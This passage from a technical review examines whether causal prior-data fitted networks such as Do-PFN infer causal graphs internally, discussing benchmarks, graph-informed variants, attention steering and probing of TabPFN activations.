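But the simulated equations make the confounder and the mediator easy to tell apart. The observed confounder follows a bell curve with a standard deviation between 1 and 3. The observed mediator is a function of a yes-or-no treatment plus noise with an average standard deviation of 0.05, so its values form at most two narrow clumps, no more than 1 apart. A network could often recognise the mediator from the shape of its column alone. This is arguably a form of causal discovery, though the statistician who regresses effects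 on summary statistics would find the same cue. The cue would be much less useful in hospital data, where a mediator such as blood pressure varies for many reasons besides the treatment.

Do-PFN-Graph was meant to show how much accuracy Do-PFN loses because it isn't given the causal graph. For each case study, Robertson and colleagues trained this variant only on SCMs with the correct graph, so it didn't have to infer the structure. Fully trained, it should do at least as well on that graph as a network trained on many graphs. But Do-PFN predicted outcomes significantly better, probably because it trained for 48 hours and Do-PFN-Graph for only 5. Robertson and colleagues suggest that the number of training datasets is a key factor. They also compare Do-PFN-Graph with Do-PFN-Short, which was trained on graphs of up to five variables and performed about as well, but Do-PFN-Short trained for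 20 hours. Without a comparison at equal training, or with both networks trained until they stop improving, we don't know how much accuracy is lost when a network isn't given the graph.

The remaining benchmark, DoWhy, is a software library for causal inference. Robertson and colleagues gave it the true graph and had it fit each equation with TabPFN, then simulate the intervention. They ran it in two ways:

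- The interventional version does not infer the noise terms of the individual unit. For the patient recorded as mild in the mediator example, it would predict the average recovery rate under the drug, 58%.
- The counterfactual version infers each unit's noise terms from its record and holds them fixed, which allows it to reach 66%.

Do-PFN had significantly lower error than the interventional version on predicted outcomes. Some of that advantage probably comes from using the individual's record, so it doesn't show that Do-PFN recovered the graph perfectly. The counterfactual version is the fairer benchmark, and Do-PFN came close to it on the CATE but less close on predicted outcomes.

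DoWhy is also a weaker standard when a variable is hidden. None of the methods received the hidden variable in the back-door and front-door cases, where Robertson and colleagues note that DoWhy loses its main advantage. Do-PFN was especially competitive in these two cases. For the front-door case, we would learn more by comparing Do-PFN with a correctly applied front-door formula.

### Identifying a graph and adjusting correctly

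One version of the Do-PFN paper puts the comparison with these benchmarks under the heading "Implicit graph identification", and the expanded version puts it under "Adjustment without graph knowledge". The first heading is a claim about what the network computes to reach its answer, but the second can be read as a claim about the answer alone. Robertson and colleagues write in the expanded version that Do-PFN adjusts "as if applying the front-door and back-door criteria", which fits that reading.

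The results support the second claim much better than the first. Some graphs differ only in ways that don't change the effect, such as the direction of an arrow between two confounders, so comparing effect estimates can't show whether a network distinguishes them. Even when the graphs imply different effects, a network could map the data directly to the right estimate for each, without first finding the graph.

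"Adjustment" is itself a generous word for what the experiments measured, since they compared only the resulting numbers.

### Results that complicate a two-step reading

Do-PFN predicts outcomes that are slightly too high, by almost the same amount with and without the treatment. For example, if it predicted recovery rates of 72% with the treatment and 62% without it, when the true rates were 70% and 60%, both predictions would be wrong but the estimated effect of 10 points would be right. This helps explain why Do-PFN compares better with DoWhy on the CATE than on outcomes. It also means that an accurate CATE does not guarantee an accurate interventional distribution.

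A wrong choice of adjustment would typically shift the predicted outcomes with and without treatment by different amounts. In the confounder version of the severity example, failing to adjust lowers the predicted recovery rate with the drug from 70% to 58% and raises the rate without it from 60% to 72%. An equal shift in both predictions looks more like a general error in the level of the outcome, which could occur under any of the four candidate procedures.

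In the unobserved-confounder case, Do-PFN's output distribution becomes wide, and its prediction intervals contain the true outcome about as often as they should. Averaging over graphs could produce this width, but a network that used only the correct graph, including the hidden confounder, should also give a wide distribution, because many sets of equations on that graph fit the data and imply different effects. Do-PFN's output distribution was also very wide in the observed-mediator case. Robertson and colleagues argue that this is because the only outside source of variation, apart from the additive noise, is a yes-or-no treatment. Uncertainty about whether the covariate is a mediator or a confounder could also widen the distribution, and the width alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

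The first version of Do-PFN was trained on graphs of up to 10 variables. It was competitive with the counterfactual version of DoWhy on 500 test datasets with 4 to 10 variables and 2 to 43 arrows, but its accuracy fell markedly on graphs of 21 to 50 variables. A later version, v1.1, trained for 96 hours on graphs of up to 60 variables and did much better on the large graphs. A textbook discovery algorithm follows the same steps for 30 variables as for 10, so the drop is some evidence that the first version had not learned a procedure that works at any size. I give this evidence little weight, because extra columns can disrupt almost any computation that relies on attention. The improvement in v1.1 doesn't favour any one candidate either, since wider training should help all four.

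Do-PFN lost little accuracy when Robertson and colleagues replaced the Gaussian noise with three other distributions, and with a mixture, but its performance dropped drastically when they doubled the variance of the Gaussian noise. A failing discovery step could explain the drop, because more noise makes causal direction harder to infer from curved relationships. But more noise also makes the effect harder to estimate when the graph is known.

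Measuring how much extra data helps at a given noise level can help separate these two difficulties. More rows improved Do-PFN's accuracy more than that of the counterfactual version of DoWhy, which already has the graph. This is the expected result if Do-PFN needs data both to work out the structure and to estimate the effect. But a regression on summary statistics would also benefit from extra data, because the statistics that separate confounders from mediators would become more precise.

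Two further results seem to fit learned regularities better than a general formula. Do-PFN stayed fairly accurate with curves it hadn't seen in training, and when noise was added before the curve instead of after it. But its accuracy fell notably when each equation used the average of the three curves from training. Its error also grew for the largest treatment effects, which Robertson and colleagues attribute to large effects being rare in the prior. That rarity wouldn't affect the back-door formula applied to the right graph. It could affect a Bayesian average over graphs, which pulls estimates towards effects that are common in the prior.

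The tests closer to real data add only limited evidence. On RealCause, a benchmark of simulated datasets fitted to real ones, v1.1 performed strongly on three of four groups of datasets. In RealCause, adjusting for the recorded covariates is guaranteed to remove all confounding, so a network that always adjusts for everything is correct. Two other datasets have widely accepted graphs with mediators. In one, about law students, test scores and earlier grades mediate the effect of race on first-year marks. The other concerns the effect of shopping events on Amazon sales profits. Do-PFN had the lowest error on the first and was not significantly worse than the best method on the second. The context consisted of real observations, but Robertson and colleagues derived the "true" effects from equations they fitted on the assumption that the accepted graph is correct.

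### CausalFM and the choice of adjustment

Ma, Frauen and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim about selection in *Foundation Models for Causal Inference via Prior-Data Fitted Networks*. They write that a model trained with CausalFM, their framework for training causal PFNs, "automatically learns to select among alternative adjustment strategies". They name back-door, front-door and instrumental-variable adjustment, and suggest that a model might avoid instrumental-variable adjustment when the instrument only weakly influences the treatment.

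In the rest of the paper, Ma and colleagues instead propose a separate network for each setting, with a prior that contains only SCMs in which that setting's assumptions hold. Before a network receives the table, the analyst uses domain knowledge to choose between the back-door, front-door and instrumental-variable settings, for example by deciding whether some variable is a valid instrument. A network trained for the instrumental-variable setting might still learn to rely less on a weak instrument, but that is a much smaller choice than the one in the claim.

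The first version of the paper, from June 2025, doesn't test whether a network can select a strategy, because Ma and colleagues trained only a back-door network, which has no other strategy to select. The network, trained on 10,000 synthetic datasets, had respectable results for covariate adjustment. Its CATE error was the lowest, or tied for lowest, on all ten synthetic benchmarks against six other methods. The margins ranged from clear (0.333 against 0.375 for the runner-up on the second benchmark) to slight (0.541 against 0.546 on the fourth). On a dataset about job training, it scored 0.581, against 0.598 for the next best method.

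Ma and colleagues keep the priors separate because of an objection to Do-PFN's mixed prior. Their example is a linear Gaussian model with an instrument $Z$, a treatment $A$, an outcome $Y$ and a hidden confounder $U$, in which

$$Y=\zeta A+\eta U+\text{noise}.$$

If $U$ has no influence on $Z$, the effect is identifiable as $\zeta=\mathrm{Cov}(Z,Y)/\mathrm{Cov}(Z,A)$. If the prior also allows $U$ to influence $Z$, every value of $\zeta$ fits the data. For any rival value $\zeta'$, the remainder $Y-\zeta'A$ can serve as the hidden confounder. Because the data are Gaussian, $Z$ is then a multiple of the remainder plus independent noise, and $A$ is a combination of $Z$ and the remainder plus independent noise. This model, with effect $\zeta'$, reproduces the data exactly.

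Under the mixed prior, therefore, even unlimited data would leave the posterior spread over many effects, and Ma and colleagues conclude that point estimates from it will be biased. Robertson and colleagues agree with the mathematics but want the network to output a wide distribution in such cases. It is less clear how often the problem arises under Do-PFN's own prior, because nonlinear equations can make it possible to tell causal models apart from data when linear equations can't.

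This makes CausalFM poor evidence for the two-step hypothesis, however well its networks perform. Its analysts do the first step themselves.

### An independent test of the adjustment step

In *Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference*, Mourao, Hajage and colleagues (2026) tested CausalPFN and ordinary TabPFN on simulated clinical data. They left out Do-PFN because it handles only continuous outcomes.

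Mourao and colleagues built two scenarios from real patient records. The first concerns how cutting the muscle around the pancreatic duct's opening affects the risk of later pancreatitis, with 570 patients and four yes-or-no confounders. The second concerns how chemotherapy affects the risk of death or relapse within five years of breast cancer surgery, with 2,260 patients and eight yes-or-no confounders. For each combination of confounders, they counted the patients, how many had the treatment and how many had the outcome. They then generated artificial patients using these frequencies, so the true effect was known and there was no hidden confounding. They generated 1,000 datasets each of 200, 500 and 1,000 patients.

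The table below gives the results for 1,000 patients. Coverage is the share of datasets in which the 95% interval contained the true ATE, and the errors are averages on the probability scale.

| Method | Pancreatitis: coverage | Pancreatitis: mean error | Breast cancer: coverage | Breast cancer: mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw comparison | 19.0% | 0.060 | 19.7% | 0.105 |
| Adjustment with logistic regression | 94.5% | 0.007 | 95.4% | −0.004 |
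| Adjustment with one TabPFN model | 88.1% | 0.026 | 86.4% | 0.036 |
| Adjustment with a TabPFN model per treatment group | 93.7% | 0.012 | 91.5% | 0.011 |
| Weighting with TabPFN | 95.2% | −0.003 | 91.1% | −0.016 |
| CausalPFN | 54.3% | 0.031 | 67.6% | 0.020 |

As the datasets in the pancreatitis scenario grew from 200 to 1,000 patients, CausalPFN's average error stayed at about 0.03 but its intervals shrank by more than half, so their coverage fell from 76.3% to 54.3%. Bias explained only part of the low coverage. When Mourao and colleagues recentred the intervals to remove the average error, coverage at 1,000 patients was still only 84.2% and 73.7%, so the intervals were also too narrow.

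The size of the true effect was 0.062 in the pancreatitis scenario and 0.101 in the other. (Mourao and colleagues give both effects as negative, but their table of patient groups implies a positive effect on pancreatitis. Flipping the sign consistently would not change the size of the errors or the coverage.) CausalPFN's error in the pancreatitis scenario was therefore about half the size of the true effect. It may have adjusted incompletely, or it may have pulled its estimate towards zero. The raw comparison is close to zero in this scenario, so either fault would produce an estimate that is too close to zero.

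Mourao and colleagues gave every method exactly the covariates it needed to adjust for, so their study doesn't test whether a PFN can find those covariates. It does show that a causal PFN can estimate effects inaccurately even when it has no structure to discover. An inaccurate estimate from Do-PFN therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it inferred the wrong graph. It is uncertain how far the numbers apply to Do-PFN, because Do-PFN has a different prior and the study covered only two scenarios, both made entirely of yes-or-no variables.

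### What agreement with known effects can exclude

Do-PFN's results are hard to explain by any of three simple procedures. A network that reported ordinary predictions would do about as well as Dont-PFN and make large errors on the mediator graphs. A network that adjusted for every covariate, holding each at its recorded value, would also make large errors on those graphs. A network that never adjusted would fail on the confounder graphs. Do-PFN's estimates evidently depend on features of the table that differ between confounders and mediators.

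All four candidate procedures have that property, but a search for an adjustment set fits the results least well, since it can't handle the front-door case or give correct individual predictions on the mediator graphs. I still wouldn't rule it out, because the published comparisons show only that Do-PFN does better than other methods in these cases, not that it comes close to the best possible answer.

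Do-PFN's good calibration is weak evidence that it doesn't choose one graph and treat it as certain. It is weak because Robertson and colleagues measured calibration separately for each case study, and none of the six consists only of tables for which two graphs that imply different effects are both plausible.

Graph averaging and a direct mapping both remain entirely possible, and greater accuracy won't show which one a model uses. By Proposition 1, they have the same target, so the closer each comes to it, the more their outputs agree on tables drawn from the prior.

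Errors may be more informative than successes here. A network that selects a single graph should sometimes select the wrong one, and its estimate should then be close to the effect that graph implies, such as −0.14 when the true effect is +0.10. A network that averages, whether by graph averaging or direct mapping, should produce intermediate values. The published plots show average errors, which hide this difference, but Robertson and colleagues have released their raw results along with the code, the trained model and the case-study datasets. Anyone could check whether the individual estimates cluster near the effects implied by single graphs, although even a clear result would not distinguish between the two kinds of averaging.

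## Experiments that give the model the causal graph

A network's error on a table can come from getting the causal structure wrong or from estimating the effect badly. Researchers can remove the first source by giving the network the true graph as an extra input and measuring how much the error falls. If the error falls, the network had not fully recovered the information in the graph from the data, or had not used it. If the error stays the same, the network may have already had the information, the graph may not matter for the effect in question, or the network may be unable to use the extra input.

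Do-PFN has no input for a graph, so the evidence comes from related networks.

### What a lower error would mean

Even a perfect network would often estimate effects more accurately if it were given the graph. In the severity example, the ATE is +0.10 under the confounder graph, which has probability 0.7, and −0.14 under the mediator graph, which has probability 0.3. Without the graph, the best estimate is 0.028, with a root-mean-square error of 0.11. With the true graph as input, the error is zero.

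Zhu and colleagues derive the general rule. Giving an ideal network the graph $G$ reduces its expected logarithmic loss by

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(y\mid do(t),x,D,G)\,\big\|\,p(y\mid do(t),x,D)\big)\Big],$$

which is the average divergence between its predictions with and without the graph. In the severity example this comes to about 0.007 nats per query. The reduction is never negative. It is zero if the data already determine the graph, and also if the graph settles only questions that don't affect the outcome.

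Lower error when the model is given the graph is not evidence against an internal discovery step, because a network that averaged perfectly over possible graphs would benefit too. A gain on large tables that already determine the effect would be more informative, because it would mean the network had missed something it could have found in the data. The published results don't report the gain separately for such tables.

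### How a network can take a graph as input

*Use What You Know* (Reuter, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) introduces a causal PFN that accepts any amount of knowledge about the graph. The user supplies a matrix with one entry for each ordered pair of variables. An entry is 1 if the first variable is an ancestor (a direct or indirect cause) of the second, −1 if it is not, and 0 if the user doesn't know. Ancestor relations are easier to supply than arrows. For example, a doctor can be sure that smoking causes cancer without knowing whether any recorded variable lies between them.

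Many of the −1 entries come from the order of events, because a later variable can't cause an earlier one. If the hospital recorded severity before prescribing the drug, the entry for "the drug causes severity" is −1. This excludes the mediator graph, so the effect is +0.10 if there are no hidden variables, as Reuter and colleagues assume throughout.

The matrix enters the network where columns exchange information. Before column $i$ draws on the other columns, the network adds a number to its attention score for each column $j$:

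$$B_{ij}=\begin{cases}+\beta_{\text{anc}} & \text{if } j \text{ is a known ancestor of } i\\ -\beta_{\text{non}} & \text{if } j \text{ is a known non-ancestor of } i\\ 0 & \text{if the relation is unknown.}\end{cases}$$

Training sets the two $\beta$ values separately for each attention head in each layer. Suppose both equal 1, and the outcome column would otherwise attend equally to a known ancestor, a column of unknown status and a known non-ancestor. The weights become 67%, 24% and 9%. The network can still read the non-ancestor, so incomplete knowledge doesn't cut off useful information. A version that blocked non-ancestors completely did worse, and it failed badly on graphs of 50 variables. The best version combined the soft bias with a graph-convolutional network, which computes a vector for each column from its place in the whole graph. These vectors are used to adjust the activations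 in every layer.

During training, Reuter and colleagues hid a random fraction of the matrix's entries so that one network would learn to work with none, some or all of them. It did about as well as separate networks trained only with the full matrix or only without it.

TabPFN-CFM, the network that Zhu and colleagues trained, takes as input one matrix of the causal graph's arrows and another that marks hidden common causes. In half of the training cases, it receives zeros instead. A user can therefore withhold the whole graph, but can't mark a single arrow as unknown, because a zero also means "no arrow".

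### How much the graph helps

Reuter and colleagues first used linear equations with Gaussian noise, where one often can't tell an arrow's direction from the data alone. On 30,000 datasets, they compared networks that had the same architecture and training and differed only in the graph input. Providing the graph lowered the error, but only slightly in absolute terms. The earlier comparison between Do-PFN and Do-PFN-Graph didn't control for differences in architecture and training.

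In one case with two variables, the treatment influences the outcome, but the opposite direction fits the data equally well. Without the matrix, the network's full prediction is an even mixture of two distributions, one for each direction. When the matrix specifies a direction, the network predicts only the distribution for that direction, even if the direction is wrong.

The mixture is evidence against the strict form of the two-step hypothesis, at least for this network and this example, because a network that selected one graph would output one of the two distributions. A direct mapping would give the same mixture, so the result is not evidence against that. Do-PFN's published calibration results don't include this kind of test.

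On more complex simulated data, with up to 52 variables and many kinds of equations, giving the network the full matrix again lowered the error. The advantage shrank as Reuter and colleagues hid more of the matrix. With all of it hidden, the squared error was no longer significantly different from that of a network trained without graphs, but the logarithmic loss was still lower, which they tentatively attribute to better training. Part of the difference between two separately trained networks may therefore not come from the graph the user supplies at test time.

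The average gain was small here too, but the graph mattered little for most datasets, so the small gain doesn't mean that the network had already found it. In most of these simulated processes, intervening on the treatment gives nearly the same distribution of outcomes as observing it. In a sample of 10,000 processes, a statistical test detected a difference in only 12.6%, and it would detect one in about 5% by chance. The reduction in squared error was close to zero except in the 20% of datasets where the two distributions differed most.

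The gains were larger on RealCause, where the recorded covariates are enough to remove confounding. Reuter and colleagues encoded this assumption in the matrix and left the relations among the covariates unknown. The table gives the error in the estimated ATE as a fraction of the true ATE, so an estimate of zero has an error of 1.

| Dataset | Network trained for ordinary prediction | Causal network, no ancestor information | Causal network, with ancestor information |
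|---|---|---|---|
| IHDP | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| ACIC | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| CPS | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| PSID | 1.03 | 0.98 | 1.09 |
| PSID, balanced | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.65 |

PSID has 141 treated and 2,266 untreated people, and every network in the table did badly on it until Reuter and colleagues reduced the untreated group to 500.

On ACIC and CPS, the causal network without ancestor information did worse than the one trained for ordinary prediction. The covariates in these datasets remove all confounding, so ordinary prediction is the right approach. The causal network also had to allow for graphs in which some confounding remains, and it evidently did not infer from the data that it could rule them out.

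One entry in the matrix shows the network that the treatment is a cause of the outcome, which could improve its estimates even if the matrix didn't help it choose the right covariates. The simulator picks the treatment and the outcome at random from the variables in a graph, so the treatment has no effect on the outcome in at least half of its processes. A network without the matrix has to give those processes some weight, which pulls its estimates towards zero. That entry may account for much of the improvement, but Reuter and colleagues don't report a test that supplies it alone.

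Knowing the causal structure does not remove most of the error either. CausalPFN, whose training data closely resemble RealCause, had errors of 0.03 on IHDP and 0.06 on ACIC, compared with 0.49 and 0.17 for the graph-informed network. The graph-informed network's remaining error must come largely from estimating the effect rather than choosing the covariates.

TabPFN-CFM shows a similar pattern on simulated data that include hidden variables. The next table gives its squared error for outcomes under intervention, averaged over 500 datasets, and the AUROC of the network's own predicted arrows. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true arrow gets a higher score than a randomly chosen absent one, so guessing scores 0.5.

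| Rows in the table | Error without the graph | Error with the graph | AUROC of the predicted arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.804 | 0.769 | 0.774 |
| 256 | 0.619 | 0.583 | 0.870 |
| 1,024 | 0.578 | 0.551 | 0.902 |

The graph made no difference to predictions without an intervention, even with 32 rows. This suggests that the network uses the graph specifically for causal questions.

The gain from supplying the graph didn't shrink as the table grew from 32 to 256 rows, although the predicted arrows became much more accurate. One might expect it to shrink if the network used its own improving estimate of the graph to predict outcomes, so the outcome prediction may not use the information behind those arrows. It is also possible that 32 rows are too few to estimate an effect well even with the right graph, or that the data can't determine the arrows that matter most. These averages can't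 show which explanation is right, and Zhu and colleagues report no error bars for them.

Supplying the graph hardly changed the error under intervention on the two real datasets with accepted graphs. The error rose from 0.455 to 0.463 on the Amazon data and fell from 0.904 to 0.896 on the law school data. The network probably hadn't already recovered the Amazon graph, since its predicted arrows had an AUROC of only 0.708. More likely, the missing arrows don't matter for this effect, or the network can't make good use of a graph on data unlike its training data.

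### What a wrong graph reveals

Reuter and colleagues also gave their network false information by reversing the sign of some entries in the matrix, and accuracy fell rapidly. It fell only gradually when they replaced the same entries with "unknown" instead. An ideal network would behave the same way if its training data never contained a false entry, because it would treat the matrix as correct.

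This experiment is more informative about the two-step hypothesis than the average gains, because the estimates change when only the graph changes and the table stays the same. A transformer with 8 to 11 million parameters, roughly the size of Do-PFN (7.3 million), can therefore learn to use a representation of causal structure when it estimates an effect, which is the second step of the hypothesis.

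But the user supplies the representation of the graph. When the matrix is blank, the network might infer a graph and process it the same way, or it might use a different computation that never involves a graph.

### A predicted graph next to a predicted outcome

TabPFN-CFM seems closer to the two-step hypothesis because it outputs its own graph. Its training loss penalizes wrong arrows in addition to the usual penalty for wrong outcomes. However, its design rules out the most direct link between the predicted graph and the predicted outcomes.

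The network first processes the observational table. A decoder averages each column's final activations over the rows and computes a probability for every possible arrow in the causal graph. To predict an outcome, the network processes the query separately, using the table's activations and the user's graph, if one was supplied. This step doesn't use the decoder's output, so deleting the decoder after training wouldn't change any predicted outcome.

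Both outputs still draw on the table's activations, and the penalty for wrong arrows pushes those activations to carry information about the graph. Researchers would have to change that information inside the network to find out whether the outcome prediction uses it. Training a second network without the penalty would at least show whether learning to predict arrows improves the outcome predictions. In their ablations, Zhu and colleagues add design changes one at a time, but these are changes to the optimiser, the activation function and similar choices.

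TabPFN-CFM predicts outcomes under intervention better than Do-PFN on Zhu and colleagues' simulated data, with an error of 0.578 against Do-PFN's 0.941 for tables of 1,024 rows. This doesn't show that learning to predict graphs helps, because TabPFN-CFM is also larger, has a different training procedure and was tested on data from its own prior.

TabPFN-CFM predicts both direct arrows and ancestor relations. A graph's arrows completely determine its ancestor relations, but the network's ability to predict both doesn't show that it derives one from the other. Zhu and colleagues sampled graphs from the predicted arrow probabilities and read off the ancestors. On data with unfamiliar equations and 1,024 rows, this gave an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.902 for the network's direct predictions of ancestors. The network must therefore have information about ancestors that its separate arrow probabilities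 don't contain. If it doesn't compute ancestors from its predicted arrows, there is even less reason to assume that it computes effects from them.

### Steering the attention of TabPFN

The networks above learned to read graphs during training. *Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts* (Li, Al Jorf and colleagues, 2026) instead imposes a graph on TabPFN v2, an existing network for ordinary prediction, without changing its weights. The method adds a constant to the scores that determine how much the outcome's token attends to selected columns. On clinical data the constant was 2, which multiplies a selected column's attention weight by about 7.4 relative to an unselected column's.

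Li and colleagues tested this on 144 simulated SCMs in which the relation between the covariates and the outcome changed between training and testing. Steering attention towards the outcome's ancestors raised the AUROC (the chance that a random positive case gets a higher score than a random negative one) by 0.011. The gain rose to 0.029 when they tuned the strength of the steering on data with the same kind of shift as the test data. A random graph with the same number of arrows gave no gain, and the benefit grew as they revealed more of the true graph. An arbitrary disturbance of the attention is therefore unlikely to have worked as well.

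Changing how the outcome attends to the covariates affected predictions, but changing how the covariates attend to one another had almost no effect. The best variables to steer towards depended on the shift. If only the mix of patients changes, effects of the outcome remain useful predictors, and steering towards the outcome's ancestors discards them. In that case, Li and colleagues found it better to steer towards its *Markov blanket*, the smallest set of variables that makes all the others uninformative about the outcome.

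The clinical results were mostly null. In two groups of patients with spinal cord injuries (250 and 266 records), steering did not reliably improve results when Li and colleagues chose its strength without using the test data. For length of stay after surgery, a fixed strength raised $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) by 0.029, but the gain fell to 0.009 and was no longer significant when they chose the strength separately within each training set.

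Even the positive results concern prediction under changing conditions, not estimating treatment effects. In the severity example, the drug and severity are both ancestors of recovery, whether severity is a confounder or a mediator. Steering attention towards ancestors would therefore change it in the same way in both cases, although severity should be adjusted for only if it is a confounder.

The experiment helps distinguish containing causal information from using it. Swelam and colleagues (2025), in *Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?*, found that a decoder can extract causal structure from TabPFN's middle layers. If the network fully used that structure when predicting, an outside graph would add less. But TabPFN's training doesn't particularly reward it for favouring causes over other good predictors, whereas Do-PFN's training on interventions does, so Do-PFN may use more of whatever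 structure its activations contain.

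## Reading causal structure from internal activations

Researchers test whether a network's activations contain a causal graph by training a second model, called a probe, to predict the graph from them. This works even if the network neither receives a graph as input nor outputs one. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a study of Do-PFN. The nearest evidence comes from TabPFN, the ordinary predictor that Do-PFN resembles, and from transformers trained on time series or text.

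### How a probe works

A researcher can use simulated tables to test whether a network's activations reveal which variables in a table cause which others, since she knows the true causal graphs for those tables.

1. She draws several thousand SCMs, generates a table from each one and runs the tables through the trained network without changing its weights. She saves the activations at a chosen layer together with the true graphs.
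2. She trains the probe to predict the arrows from the activations. The simplest version is a linear probe, $\hat y=g(Wh+b)$, where $h$ is an activation vector, training sets $W$ and $b$, and $g$ turns the result into a probability. An arrow involves two columns, so a graph probe often computes a "parent" vector for one column and a "child" vector for the other, and uses their product as the score.
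3. She tests the probe on tables from new SCMs. If she used new rows from the old SCMs instead, the probe could recognise a familiar process and recall its graph.
4. She repeats the procedure with controls.

The controls are necessary because a table contains all the available evidence about its graph, so a powerful enough probe could do the causal discovery itself and score well on almost any activations that preserve the table. Training the same probe on the raw table shows how well it does without the network. Training it on activations from a copy of the network with random weights shows how much the architecture contributes, since even an untrained transformer mixes information across columns and rows.

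Another control replaces the true labels with random ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on random ones. A probe that gets 90% of the real labels right and 85% of the random ones succeeds mostly by memorising. But this control can't detect a probe that does causal discovery itself, because random labels contain no causal structure to discover. The comparisons with raw tables and untrained networks therefore matter more when probing for graphs.

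Barez and colleagues also distinguish a property that a representation encodes from one that a probe computes from the representation. They recommend using the simplest probe that works. If only a complex probe succeeds, the probe may have done the computation that the researcher wants to attribute to the network.

### Decoding graphs from TabPFN

*Does TabPFN Understand Causal Structures?* is the most direct attempt to extract a causal graph from a PFN trained only to predict. Swelam and colleagues, including Jake Robertson and Frank Hutter, who also worked on Do-PFN, froze the weights of TabPFN v2 and trained a decoder with 3.6 million parameters to predict the graph's arrows.

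TabPFN v2 computes a vector of 192 numbers for each cell of a table. The decoder starts with 30 learned vectors per column and updates them with information from the cells, using attention across rows and across columns. It summarises these vectors by their maximum, minimum, mean and standard deviation, then computes the parent and child vectors that determine each arrow's probability. The training loss also penalises graphs with cycles.

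Swelam and colleagues trained the decoder for 100,000 steps on 32 datasets at a time. They tested it on 500 datasets, each with 5 to 20 variables and no hidden variables. Each test dataset had 300 observational rows and 300 rows in which the simulator had intervened on one variable.

The scores appear only in plots, without numerical values, so the findings are mostly rankings. The decoder's AUROC was close to that of AVICI, a transformer trained specifically for causal discovery, and higher than those of the classical methods GIES, IGSP and DCDI. DCDI was slow, so it was run on only 50 datasets. The decoder also beat the classical methods on average precision, which measures how many of the highest-scoring arrows are real. However, as the number of variables grew, the decoder's average precision fell and trailed AVICI's by a wider margin.

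We can't learn much about TabPFN from the decoder's win over the classical methods. Swelam and colleagues generated their data with AVICI's pipeline, so the decoder and AVICI had both trained on the kind of data used in the test, while the classical methods had not.

The controls are better evidence. The decoder had higher average precision with activations from the trained TabPFN than with those from a randomly initialised one, or with the cell vectors that enter TabPFN's first layer. Training therefore makes TabPFN's activations more useful for finding arrows. Swelam and colleagues also deliberately fine-tuned a copy of TabPFN to classify less accurately, and the decoder produced worse graphs from its activations. They infer that good prediction and causal information go together, but this kind of fine-tuning could damage any information in the network, causal or not.

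It is less clear how much of the discovery TabPFN does. The full system has 6 million parameters. About 2.4 million are in the frozen part, TabPFN's first four layers, so the decoder is larger than the network it reads. The decoder also attends across both rows and columns, as AVICI does, so it is well equipped to find graphs by itself. When Swelam and colleagues removed the decoder and passed the learned vectors through TabPFN's own layers, the system performed worse than with any other design they tried. TabPFN may supply useful information, such as measures of how closely columns are related, from which the decoder works out the graph.

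Activations from layers 4 to 6 of TabPFN's 12 layers gave the best results. Swelam and colleagues suggest that the middle layers contain the causal information and that the last layers specialise in prediction. But their decoder normally has as many layers as the part of TabPFN that it reads. If they followed that rule when comparing layers, the decoder's size also varied.

### Finding connections without finding directions

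A high AUROC can hide a failure that matters a great deal for adjustment. Suppose a graph has 20 variables and 40 arrows. There are 380 possible arrows, so 340 are absent, of which 40 are the true arrows reversed. Now imagine a decoder that identifies every connected pair but can't tell the direction of any arrow. It gives each true arrow the same score as its reverse and a lower score to everything else. Its AUROC, with ties counted as half, is

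$$\frac{300+0.5\times40}{340}=0.94.$$

Only half of its top-scoring arrows are real, so its average precision is about 0.5. In the severity example, this decoder would be useless for choosing an adjustment, because the confounder and mediator graphs connect the same three pairs of variables and differ only in the direction of the arrow between severity and the drug.

Knowing which columns are connected often helps TabPFN predict, but knowing the directions of those connections is less useful. A decoder that finds connections better than directions would fit an AUROC close to AVICI's combined with a growing gap in average precision. A decoder that adds many false connections would also fit this pattern. Scoring connections and directions separately would show which explanation is right.

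Average precision fell partly because true arrows make up a smaller share of the possible arrows in larger graphs. That can't explain why AVICI's scores fell less. Swelam and colleagues found that their decoder performed worst on dense graphs whose arrows are spread over many variables. They suggest that TabPFN mainly captures information about the variable it must predict, and less about other relations in the table.

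The decoder also received information about arrow directions that Do-PFN doesn't get. Each cell had a label showing whether the simulator had set its value, and half of the rows in each test dataset came from interventions. If the simulator sets the drug in the severity example, 50% of patients in the confounder model are severely ill with or without it. In the mediator model, 80% are severely ill with the drug and 20% without it. Comparing the two averages therefore distinguishes the models, although their observational tables are identical. A quarter of the decoder's training datasets were purely observational, but none of the test datasets were, so the results don't show how well anyone could decode arrow directions from the observational tables that Do-PFN receives.

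### Does TabPFN compute in stages?

Under the two-step hypothesis, Do-PFN computes the causal structure as an intermediate result before it computes the effect. Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026), in *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, looked for a much simpler intermediate result in TabPFN v2. They gave it a table generated by $z=ab+c$ and trained linear probes on its activations for new rows. The probes recovered the product $ab$ well from the middle layers, but less well towards the final layers. Gupta et al. conclude that TabPFN first multiplies and then adds.

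But a linear probe could recover $ab$ even if TabPFN never computed it as a separate step. In another experiment, Gupta and colleagues found that linear probes could recover the final answer $z$ from layer 5, and that the inputs were also readable at that depth from the token that produces the answer. Since

$$ab=z-c,$$

any activations from which linear probes can recover both $z$ and $c$ also allow a linear probe to recover $ab$. If $z$ is 10 and $c$ is 4, the probe only has to subtract one from the other to get 6.

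The order in which the probes succeed doesn't support staged computation either. The probe for $ab$ improved sharply at layer 6, but the answer probe already did very well at layer 5. In the answer's token, $ab$ became readable at about the same depth as the answer. TabPFN may well compute in stages, but these results don't establish it. Better evidence would be a layer from which a probe can recover $ab$ but not yet $z$.

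The same problem would arise in probing for a causal graph. A probe might recover "severity is a confounder" from a layer that already contains the estimated effect and the raw and adjusted comparisons, because an estimate close to the adjusted comparison suggests that severity is a confounder. The probe could succeed even if the network did not use that fact to produce the estimate.

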